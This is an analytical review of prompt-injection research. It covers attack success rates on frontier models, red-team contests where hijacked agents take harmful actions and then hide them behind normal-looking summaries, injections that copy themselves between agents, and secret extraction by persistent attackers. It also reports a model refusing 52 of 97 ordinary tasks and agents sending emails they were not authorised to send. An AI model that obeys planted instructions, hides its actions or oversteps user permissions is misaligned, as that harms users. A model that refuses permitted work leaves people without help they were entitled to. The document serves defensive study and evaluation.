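OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives several results for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One row of the table below comes from a separate update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August version of Sol. The figures are failure rates, so lower is better.

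| Test of indirect injection | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks on connected apps | 0% | Dropped as too easy |
| Attacks by OpenAI's attacker model, per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| 1,810 attacks from public contests, within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Message board with planted instructions | 52% | 0% |

Sol's failure rate ranges from 0% to 52%, depending on the test. The message board test is an extreme case because OpenAI repeatedly revised it to provoke bad behaviour. Still, a reader who saw only the first row would conclude that OpenAI had solved the problem a month before Astra came out.

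The second row uses GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find successful attacks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built it because its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the test resembles the training. Astra's failure rate was 18 times lower than Sol's on GPT-Red's attacks, but only about 3 times lower on the contest attacks, which came from outsiders. Astra is clearly harder to attack than Sol, but the contest is probably a better measure of how much harder.

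Some of OpenAI's newer models do worse. Cross gives failure rates on indirect attacks of 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.20% for GPT-6 Luna, both in their October update.

For Anthropic's models, safeguards outside the model make a large difference. VentureBeat reports results from the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which was tested as a browser agent in 129 environments. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded, down from 50.7% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. With safeguards, the rate was 0.5%, and with the model's extended reasoning also switched off, no attempt succeeded in any environment. That is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the environments were a random sample of real ones, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of real environments.

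New tests can also find weaknesses that older ones missed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses long workplace tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its makers describe it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

### Contests with human attackers

The contest attacks in OpenAI's test came from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan runs. Dziemian and colleagues analysed an early round, with support from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The models used tools such as email in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer through its screen in 8.

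An attacker could edit one piece of what the agent read. The attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, showed no sign of it in its final reply. For example, the agent might mark an urgent email as read and then give the user a normal-looking summary. Concealment matters for the theory because most of its guarantees assume that the learner observes its own violations, and a user who sees a normal summary doesn't know there is a violation to report.

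Excluding duplicates, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, if at all. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models, so a weakness found in one product can threaten others.

These rates depend on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the reply, and ask for judging only if it seemed to have worked. The same successes make up 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging. The conditions also favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation beforehand and knew the exact action to aim for, though each attack had only one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often real attacks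 succeed. The success rates also don't measure how much useful work the more cautious models gave up.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
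| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's attacks) | 32% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, same test) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula can be badly wrong. Consider three systems that each fail on 1% of single attempts, averaged over 100 tasks:

- Every task has a 1% chance of failure each time. After 100 attempts per task, attackers have broken about 63 of the tasks.
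- Ten tasks have a 10% chance each time and the other 90 never fail. After 100 attempts per task, attackers have broken ten.
- One task always fails and the other 99 never do. Further attempts add nothing, and attackers have broken one.

A single-attempt rate cannot distinguish between these systems. If some tasks are easier to attack than others, the formula, which assumes independent attempts, overstates the share of tasks that attackers eventually break. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern. According to VentureBeat's report on the company's February 2026 system card, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the share broken at least once rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts at 17.8% would have reached 79% after eight. With safeguards, the share after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

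An attacker who studies each failure, however, can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate for every model. On average, the attackers neither ran out of attacks nor became much more efficient.

Attacks can also spread without further effort by the attacker. According to Cross, OpenAI's red team found injections that made an agent copy them into its own emails, files and messages. This happened in simulated environments, but the same mechanism could expose one agent after another.

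For a deployed assistant, the number of attacks matters as much as the success rate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in production. Suppose an assistant reads a million pages and one in 10,000 contains an attack. At a success rate of 0.21%, the expected number of breaches is about 0.2. If every page contained an attack, the expected number would be 2,100. As long as the model and the mix of attacks stay the same, expected positive violation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. Sublinear violation would require the success rate to keep falling, which requires someone to keep updating the defence.

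### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

A static attack uses text written in advance, while an adaptive attacker watches how the agent responds and revises the attack. "Adaptive" can also describe an attacker who knows which defence is in place, and He et al. use separate terms for the two meanings. A static test measures resistance to known attacks, and a developer can train on similar ones, so a good score is weak evidence of resistance to new attacks.

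Prompt injection defences can perform much worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a range of published defences and recorded the most successful static and adaptive attack against each. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these attacks was 21.7% for static and 41.8% for adaptive. Some of the defences that looked strongest in static tests failed up to half the time against adaptive attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

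Earlier results had supported the same conclusion. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of eight defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve defences against injections and jailbreaks, and its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In its contest, people attacked ten models and five defences on AgentDojo tasks. An attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, which is harder than just hijacking the agent.

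Part of the gap may come from the number of attempts rather than from adaptation. In He and colleagues' tests, the static attack gets one pass at each task, while the adaptive attackers get about 250 attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 250 independent attempts, even if the attacker learns nothing from them. A fairer comparison would give both kinds of attack the same number of attempts. The distinction hardly matters to a developer, though, because real attackers can both persist and adapt.

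An adaptive test can be too weak. *RAISED* (2026) describes testing its own and other defences with PISmith, a program that learns to write injections by trial and error. For most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from. The paper rightly does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks. A search for attacks can show only that the worst case is at least as bad as the attacks it finds, so a failed search puts no limit on the worst case.

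### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

A natural response is to collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. In November 2026, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported that agents trained on more attacks had come out easier to hijack. The study behind the report is He and colleagues' *PIPETTE*. Their comparison had three stages:

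1. Two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked a model on 560 practice tasks and saved every successful injection. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and saved 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and saved 4,282.
2. He and colleagues trained copies of the model on each collection. They used either reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, or imitation of correct runs.
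3. They tested each copy on 40 AgentDojo tasks with one static attack and two adaptive attackers, which had about 250 attempts per task, and recorded the highest of the three success rates.

They also measured benign utility on 97 AgentDojo tasks. Each cell below gives the result for RL-Hammer's attacks first and for PISmith's second:

| Model and training | Tasks hijacked, of 40 | Benign utility | Benign utility before training |
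|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 / 19 | 55% / 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 / 5 | 49% / 54% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 / 11 | 30% / 26% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 / 8 | 15% / 16% | 40% |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only the first of these differences is large. The other two are one task and two tasks out of 40. If the collections were equally good, a result this lopsided in either direction would be common. The evidence therefore supports the modest conclusion that collecting more attacks does not reliably give a better defence.

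The trained agents in the headline were easier to hijack than other trained agents, not than untrained ones. Zorz notes that the team chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on all of them against the original Qwen3-4B. Even the weaker of that model's trained copies resisted about half the time.

He and colleagues suspect that the attack programs repeat themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, it earns more reward by reusing it than by looking for another. Both programs have rules to encourage variety, but these compare wording, so a program can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To check for repetition, they sorted the attacks by technique and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques in each collection explained attacks the programs had never produced. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35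 on Llama-3.1-8B, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the early stages.

Their own system rewards the attack program for finding new techniques, and its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's task. The resulting agents failed on at most 4 of the 40 tasks under adaptive attack. The hardened Qwen3-4B finished 63 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 60 before training, so the loss of useful work seen in the table was avoidable. However, the agents and the program that rewrote the attacks were all small models. A stronger attacker might find techniques that the training missed.

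### Users who manipulate the assistant

Attacks by the user are easier for an assistant to handle, because it can refuse the whole request and lose nothing of value. Against an indirect injection, it has to ignore the planted text and still finish an honest user's task. This may partly explain why direct attacks succeed less often. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held that year in which nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. The gap was wider for actions that the rules prohibited, at 4.2% against 36.8%. A selection of the contest's best attacks then succeeded against most models in nearly every scenario within ten queries.

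Newer models almost always resist simple attempts to override their instructions. TechRepublic reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and OpenAI gives a failure rate of 0.01% for Astra. Longer and more elaborate attempts succeed more often. OpenAI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, for cyberattacks. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These tests left out the classifiers that also screen requests in production.

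Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides comparable results for several companies. It includes tests of 54 models against jailbreaks, some of them over several turns, that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the chance against Gemini 4 Neon was 6.2%.

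In a conversation, the attacker can adapt within a single attempt. OpenAI tests this with automated attackers that probe the model, respond to its answers and change strategy. The model passes at a budget of $n$ attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which is closer to a worst-case measure than an average is. Astra did better on this measure than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those used in its training. But the measure becomes noisier as $n$ grows, because the program that grades the replies must be right every time. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless conversations, a perfectly safe model would fail 39% of the time at a budget of 100. In August, OpenAI called its results from such a test directional rather than definitive.

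Persistence can also defeat instructions to keep a secret. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model's context, learning from the replies over hundreds of rounds. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, it eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all the secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so later. The only defence that leaked nothing was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each reply before it went out.

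Most of these tests use requests that are harmful whoever makes them, so refusing is always correct. A customer who lies about owning an account, however, asks for something the real owner is entitled to. Refusing everyone who makes that request stops the fraud but also fails honest customers, and a jailbreak test would not measure that failure.

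## From 2025: defences that limit what untrusted content can cause

Most of the defences in those tests depend on the model recognising an attack. Another approach is to assume that untrusted text will sometimes mislead the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. The program-code filter that leaked no secrets is an example.

Such limits also restrict legitimate uses. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs make agents more secure by deliberately preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks.

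### CaMeL on one task

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant into a privileged model, which can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) built on this idea with a system called CaMeL.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, uses this task to explain the steps:

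1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
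4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

A label records where a value came from and who may read it, and a policy is a small function that allows or denies a tool call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

If the email contains an instruction to forward all the user's mail to an attacker, the quarantined model may obey, but it has no tool for forwarding mail, and the program has no such step. The attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address for Bob. The program then runs as planned but sends the reminder to the attacker. The 2023 design had this weakness, which the policy check in step 4 fixes. How well the check works depends on the policy, which somebody has to write and maintain.

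### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, labels data and restricts where it can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use it in an agent called FIDES. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, combining a trusted file for Ann, Ben and Cara with an untrusted email for Ben, Cara and Dev gives untrusted text that only Ben and Cara may read.

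FIDES checks rules like these before a tool call:

- The agent may take an action with consequences only if its decision rests entirely on trusted data.
- The agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read them.

The second rule alone does not stop an injection from hijacking the agent, but it limits who can receive the data.

A simple agent with these rules soon gets stuck, because a single untrusted email in the conversation makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables whose contents the planning model cannot see. To send three emails to a colleague, the planning model gives the messaging tool the name of the variable that holds them, so the text of the emails never influences the decision to send them.

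CaMeL writes its whole program before it reads anything, whereas FIDES chooses one action at a time. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any of the last three emails asks for a meeting. FIDES asks a quarantined model that can answer only yes or no, and shows the answer to the planning model. The answer is still untrusted, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction. CaMeL can also handle this task, but its program has to include both possibilities from the start.

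The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Task completion is the average over the benchmark's four environments when there is no attack, and the attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, no policy checks | 152 | 84% |
| Simple agent, policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
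| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 50% |

The policy checks stopped every attack but halved the simple agent's task completion rate. FIDES recovered 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. With the stronger model o1, FIDES's lead over the simple agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

The zeros depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Developers don't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so they must either trust some fields that an attacker might reach or distrust more fields and have the agent complete fewer tasks.

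### When agents give each other instructions

Many systems divide a task among several agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that such a system can be insecure even if every agent in it uses CaMeL. In their example, a user wants a summary of job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address:

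1. A database agent fetches the records. Its privileged model never sees them, so its program does not change.
2. A coordinating agent gets a summary from its quarantined model. Its program does not change either.
3. The coordinating agent pastes the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats these instructions as its user's request. Its privileged model therefore reads the attacker's text and adds a step that emails the data out.

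Multi-CaMeL prevents this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned, and data keep their labels when they move to another agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks on MultiAgentDojo, their version of AgentDojo for several agents. They measured task completion there and on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. These are averages over five models:

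| | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed, MultiAgentDojo | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |
| Tasks completed, AssetOpsBench | 79.5% | 57.9% | 54.7% |

On AssetOpsBench, Multi-CaMeL's task completion rate is 3.2 percentage points lower than that of CaMeL applied to each agent. On MultiAgentDojo, where the attacks took place, it is about 9 points lower. Most of the drop from unprotected agents comes from using CaMeL at all. Compared with those agents, Multi-CaMeL's completion rate is about 25 points lower on AssetOpsBench and 32 points lower on MultiAgentDojo.

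The drop in performance varies a lot between models. On MultiAgentDojo, GPT-5.5 fell from 87% to 66% and GPT-4.1 from 78% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test, and fell only from 91% to 84% on the other 45.

None of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so for this model the test measures CaMeL's drawbacks but not its benefit. Tests with adaptive attacks might still show a benefit.

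The main reason to trust Multi-CaMeL is its design, which keeps injected text away from the models that plan. The test is weaker evidence, since no successes in 949 attacks is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. However, the current interpreter can miss indirect dependencies, such as a value that changes according to an untrusted condition. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran their tests without data policies, so an attack that only swapped a recipient's address could still have worked.

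### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), published in November, presents PlanTERS, a framework for proving what such defences guarantee. It covers agents whose plan is fixed before they read untrusted content. A monitor made of trusted code allows or denies every tool call.

PlanTERS compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. A very strict standard, under which nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data, would rule out useful assistants, such as one that answers meeting requests with the user's calendar.

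Let $L$ be the set of pairs of private values that an attacker can tell apart by sending the agent some input and watching its messages. The agent is relatively secure if

$$L(\text{agent}) \subseteq L(\text{reference agent}).$$

An injection must not reveal anything to the attacker that the plan itself would not. If an injection makes the meeting assistant send the calendar, the agent still passes, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same thing, but it fails if the injection also makes it send a password reset code.

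This definition can be too lenient. Suppose an agent lets anyone check one guess at a four-digit PIN. An attacker can tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so $L(\text{reference agent})$ already contains every pair. An injection that sends the whole PIN adds no new pairs, so the agent still counts as relatively secure, even though a wrong guess would eliminate only one of 10,000 PINs. Dongol also defines a stricter, uniform version that excludes this case, and the theorem below satisfies it.

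### The fence theorem

The theorem concerns a "fence", which takes tools away from the agent when it first reads untrusted content. For example, Alice asks for a summary of an email, and the agent has her account number in memory. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number. Without a fence, the fetch would send the number to the attacker. The fence removes the agent's web tool when it opens the email, so the monitor denies the fetch, and Alice still gets her summary.

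Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by permanently revoking every tool an injection can call. Before that read, the model has no injected instruction to obey. Afterwards, the monitor denies every injected call, and the attacker cannot see the denials. Removing the denied calls therefore leaves a run of the reference agent with the same visible messages. The full proof is machine-checked in Isabelle.

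The theorem has several conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injection that can also overwrite a stored value might get past the fence, because the plan may send that value later.
- The model obeys injections on a schedule that does not depend on private data or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing or any refused calls. The comparison also covers only runs in which equally many messages reach the attacker between reads, so it ignores leaks through the number of messages alone.
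- Trusted code runs the plan, and every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- A tool call returns no data from the tool, only whether the monitor allowed it. Untrusted content arrives through separate reads that do not depend on what the agent asked, which excludes a search engine run by the attacker.
- The run ends. For runs that may go on for ever, the model must not obey injections for ever.

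The agent has to lose its tools before it reads the email. If it loses them a step later, an injection can send out anything already in memory. An agent that handles one email after another can get its tools back only after a new session has cleared the earlier emails from the model's context.

The theorem covers only information leaks. An injection that makes an agent delete files reveals nothing to the attacker, so it does not violate relative security.

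The fence theorem is analogous to the regret bounds against the always-safe comparator, though no known result connects the two. Both guarantees are firm because the standard of comparison is restricted. If a task requires a reply to an email and the fence removes the tool for sending messages, the reference agent cannot reply either, so the comparison does not count the loss. A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, just as a learner that always holds can satisfy a regret bound when the always-safe comparator earns almost nothing. Dongol therefore advises checking task completion separately.

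The analogy is limited because relative security compares what an attacker can find out and involves no rewards. The restrictions also have different origins, since the adversary determines which policies are always safe in online learning, while a developer decides which tools a fence removes and can choose a less restrictive fence.

### When the agent has to act on what it reads

How much isolation costs depends on how much the untrusted text has to decide. Consider three requests:

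- "Send my manager a summary of this email." The email affects only the content of the message.
- "If this email asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar." The email decides whether to add an event, and supplies the details.
- "Do whatever Julia asks in this email." The email decides which actions to take.

CaMeL and FIDES can handle the first two, but the third defeats the purpose of isolation. A program written in advance would have to include every action Julia might request, and anyone who could write in her name could then choose among them.

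Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right actions depend on what the agent reads. The actions depend on it in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks most of the resulting payments and account changes, as its rules require, even though the user wanted them in these tasks.

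One compromise is to let the quarantined model choose from a short list of actions. Costa and colleagues give the example of scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. But an attacker who controls the email the model reads can influence the choice, so the risk depends on the most harmful action on the list.

*APPA* (2026) describes how one untrusted read can block all of an agent's remaining work if labels can only become stricter. It adds rules for recovering from a blocked call, so that the agent does not have to abandon the task.

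Programs written in advance also become unwieldy when an agent operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), each program needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The paper's isolated agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took. For example, if a program included a step for closing cookie notices, an advertisement disguised as one could lead the agent to a malicious site.

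### Asking the user

A user can often check things that an agent cannot. If an email from a supplier gives a new bank account number, the agent can only trace the number to an untrusted source, but the user can phone the supplier. Asking the user can therefore let the agent complete tasks that isolation would otherwise block.

The main drawback is the demand on the user's attention. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, whose users approve about 93% of its coding agent's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The approval rate alone does not show carelessness, because if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of all requests. The useful figure would be the share of dangerous requests that users approve.

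Kim and colleagues' Flowsh applies information-flow control to the command line so that it asks the user for approval less often. It tracks which files and websites a command reads, and asks only if the resulting action might break a rule. It holds back changes to files until the check is complete and blocks doubtful network requests, because data can't be recalled once a server has them.

Researchers compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox, the alternative that completed the most tasks. The sandbox asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe.

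| Tasks | Approval requests per completed task | Change in task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.8 times fewer | −7.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 22.5 times fewer | −9.7 points |

Flowsh still sends users a request for every unsafe action, so fewer requests improve security only if users examine the remaining ones more carefully. The experiments did not measure whether they do.

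What the user approves also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the approval lets the agent send one message with any content. An injection can use up that approval by sending private data, and the monitor then blocks Alice's real reply. If she instead approves the exact message, the agent can send nothing else. An attacker who can see when messages are sent may still learn something, because if the private data happen to match the approved reply, the injected copy goes out one step early.

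An agent can also ask questions before it reads anything untrusted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a method in which the agent asks for missing security-critical values, which might include a payment recipient, while it is still writing the plan. An attacker's page then can't influence the question, but the agent has to know in advance what it will need to ask.

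## Proofs that an agent cannot always tell a poisoned message from a genuine one

An agent can get evidence that an attacker did not write by asking its user a question, but sometimes no such evidence is available. Suppose an email asks an assistant to arrange a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and it reads the same whether or not the approval is real. Isolation would block the refund in either case, so an employee with a genuine approval would not get paid. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use a case like this to argue that future attacks will rely less on hidden instructions and more on false context.

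### Judging a request by its context

Their analysis starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) proposed that privacy depends on whether others gather and share information according to the norms of its context. For example, a doctor may share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes such norms with five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which sets the conditions for passing the information on. Changing one parameter can make a flow of information inappropriate. For example, passers-by can see people in a public square, but a video camera changes the transmission principle because the people it films cannot see who is watching.

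Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to an agent's actions. For the refund, they might look like this:

| Parameter | Question for the agent | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request? | The employee, or someone posing as the employee |
| Recipient | Who receives the result? | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The employee's and the company's |
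| Information type | What exactly would the agent do? | Start a payment |
| Transmission principle | On whose authority? | The department head's |

For any of these, an attacker can supply a false value that would make the action appropriate if true. Even if the agent gets all five right, an attacker can mislead it about whether the action serves the user. For example, an email might ask the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If this is true, confirming helps the user.

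### The theorem

Let $o$ be everything the agent observes before it decides, including its memory, tool outputs and the results of any checks. Let $\pi(o)$ be the probability that it then takes a particular action. Consider two situations:

- In $w^+$, the action is appropriate.
- In $w^-$, the action is inappropriate. An attacker has created this situation by changing only inputs that the attacker controls, and nothing the agent has verified rules it out.

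If the agent observes the same $o$ in both situations, then

$$\underbrace{\pi(o)}_{\text{acts on the forgery}} + \underbrace{1-\pi(o)}_{\text{blocks the genuine request}} = 1.$$

At least one of the two errors therefore has a probability of 1/2 or more. An agent that does not randomise is certain to make one of them.

The proof is a single line, so the theorem's importance depends on how often such pairs of situations occur. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not prove that such pairs occur in every deployment. They add a corollary that if every available set of checks leaves at least one such pair, no choice of checks avoids the trade-off. They argue informally that this condition will often hold, since an attacker can invent any number of contexts and each kind of check covers only some of them.

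The theorem no longer applies to a pair of cases if verification makes the agent's observations differ between them. For example, if the agent looks up the approval in company records that the attacker cannot alter, it will find the approval in only one of the two cases. A digital signature may not be enough, because it can confirm which account sent the email about the meeting but not that the client has been waiting since Monday.

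In the theorem's terms, isolation sets $\pi(o)$ to 0 for any action that untrusted text would have to authorise. The agent then never acts on the forgery, but it also always blocks the genuine request, which is one reason isolated agents complete fewer tasks.

Dongol's relative security excludes some of these cases because it does not count an injection as a breach if a genuine email would have revealed the same thing. For example, an agent that answers every email with its user's calendar does not need to distinguish genuine emails from poisoned ones.

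### Choosing between the two errors

The theorem gives equal weight to acting on a forgery and blocking a genuine request, and it ignores how common forgeries are. To decide whether to act or block, the agent or its developer needs to estimate the harm from each error and the share of messages that are forged. Suppose 1,000 messages look identical and 1% are forged. Acting on a forgery does 200 units of harm, and blocking a genuine request does 1. Acting on all the messages would then do 2,000 units of harm, and blocking them all would do 990.

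| Probability of acting | Forgeries acted on | Genuine requests blocked | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 990 | 990 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 495 | 1,495 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 2,000 |

The expected loss per message is 0.99 for holding and 2 for acting, so holding is better. Randomising between them gives an expected loss somewhere in between. Holding is better whenever more than 1/201 of messages, or about 0.5%, are forged. That share can also change with the agent's policy, since acting on such messages gives attackers a reason to send more forgeries.

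An imperfect check can still be worthwhile. Suppose it adds a loss of 0.2 per message and passes every genuine request and 5% of forgeries. On average, 0.5 of the ten forgeries get through, making up about 0.05% of the messages that pass. This is well below the break-even share, so the agent should act on every message that passes. The expected total loss is 200 from the checks plus 100 from the remaining forgeries, compared with 990 from always holding. The theorem still applies to forgeries that pass the check, but they now do much less damage in total.

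### Experiments with false context

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how agents handle context in practice, using an email assistant. Its instructions allowed it to send emails when appropriate, for example when the user had authorised it. In those cases it was told to send them without first asking the user, which ruled out one of the simplest forms of verification.

The first test used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. In each pair, one email claimed that the assistant already had authority to reply, and the other was neutral. Each assistant read the emails under two kinds of user request, one only to read them and one that authorised replies. The table shows how often each assistant sent an email. SecAlign is a version of Llama that Meta trained to resist prompt injection.

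| User's request and type of email | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only, neutral email | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reading only, email claims authority | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies authorised, neutral email | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies authorised, email claims authority | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The safety training raised unauthorised sending from 54.0% to 88.2% for emails that claimed authority. But the claim itself added only about four percentage points for Llama and three for SecAlign, and both models often sent emails without authorisation even when nobody had lied to them. They failed mainly because they overlooked the limits of the user's request, even though they could see them.

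Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training may have assumed a simpler setting where external text should never lead to an action, and that this conflicted with the assistant's conditional permission to send. The result covers one trained model and one set of emails, so it does not show that safety training generally has this effect. Neither model sent anything when tested on a separate set of 4,300 injections written by people, but SecAlign flagged only 54.6% of them as suspicious, compared with 89.8% for the original Llama.

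Two classifiers also failed to separate the paired emails. Their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. This is unsurprising, because the developers had trained them to find typical injection phrases, which these emails did not contain. A better classifier could learn to spot claims of authority, but it could not tell from the email alone whether those claims were true.

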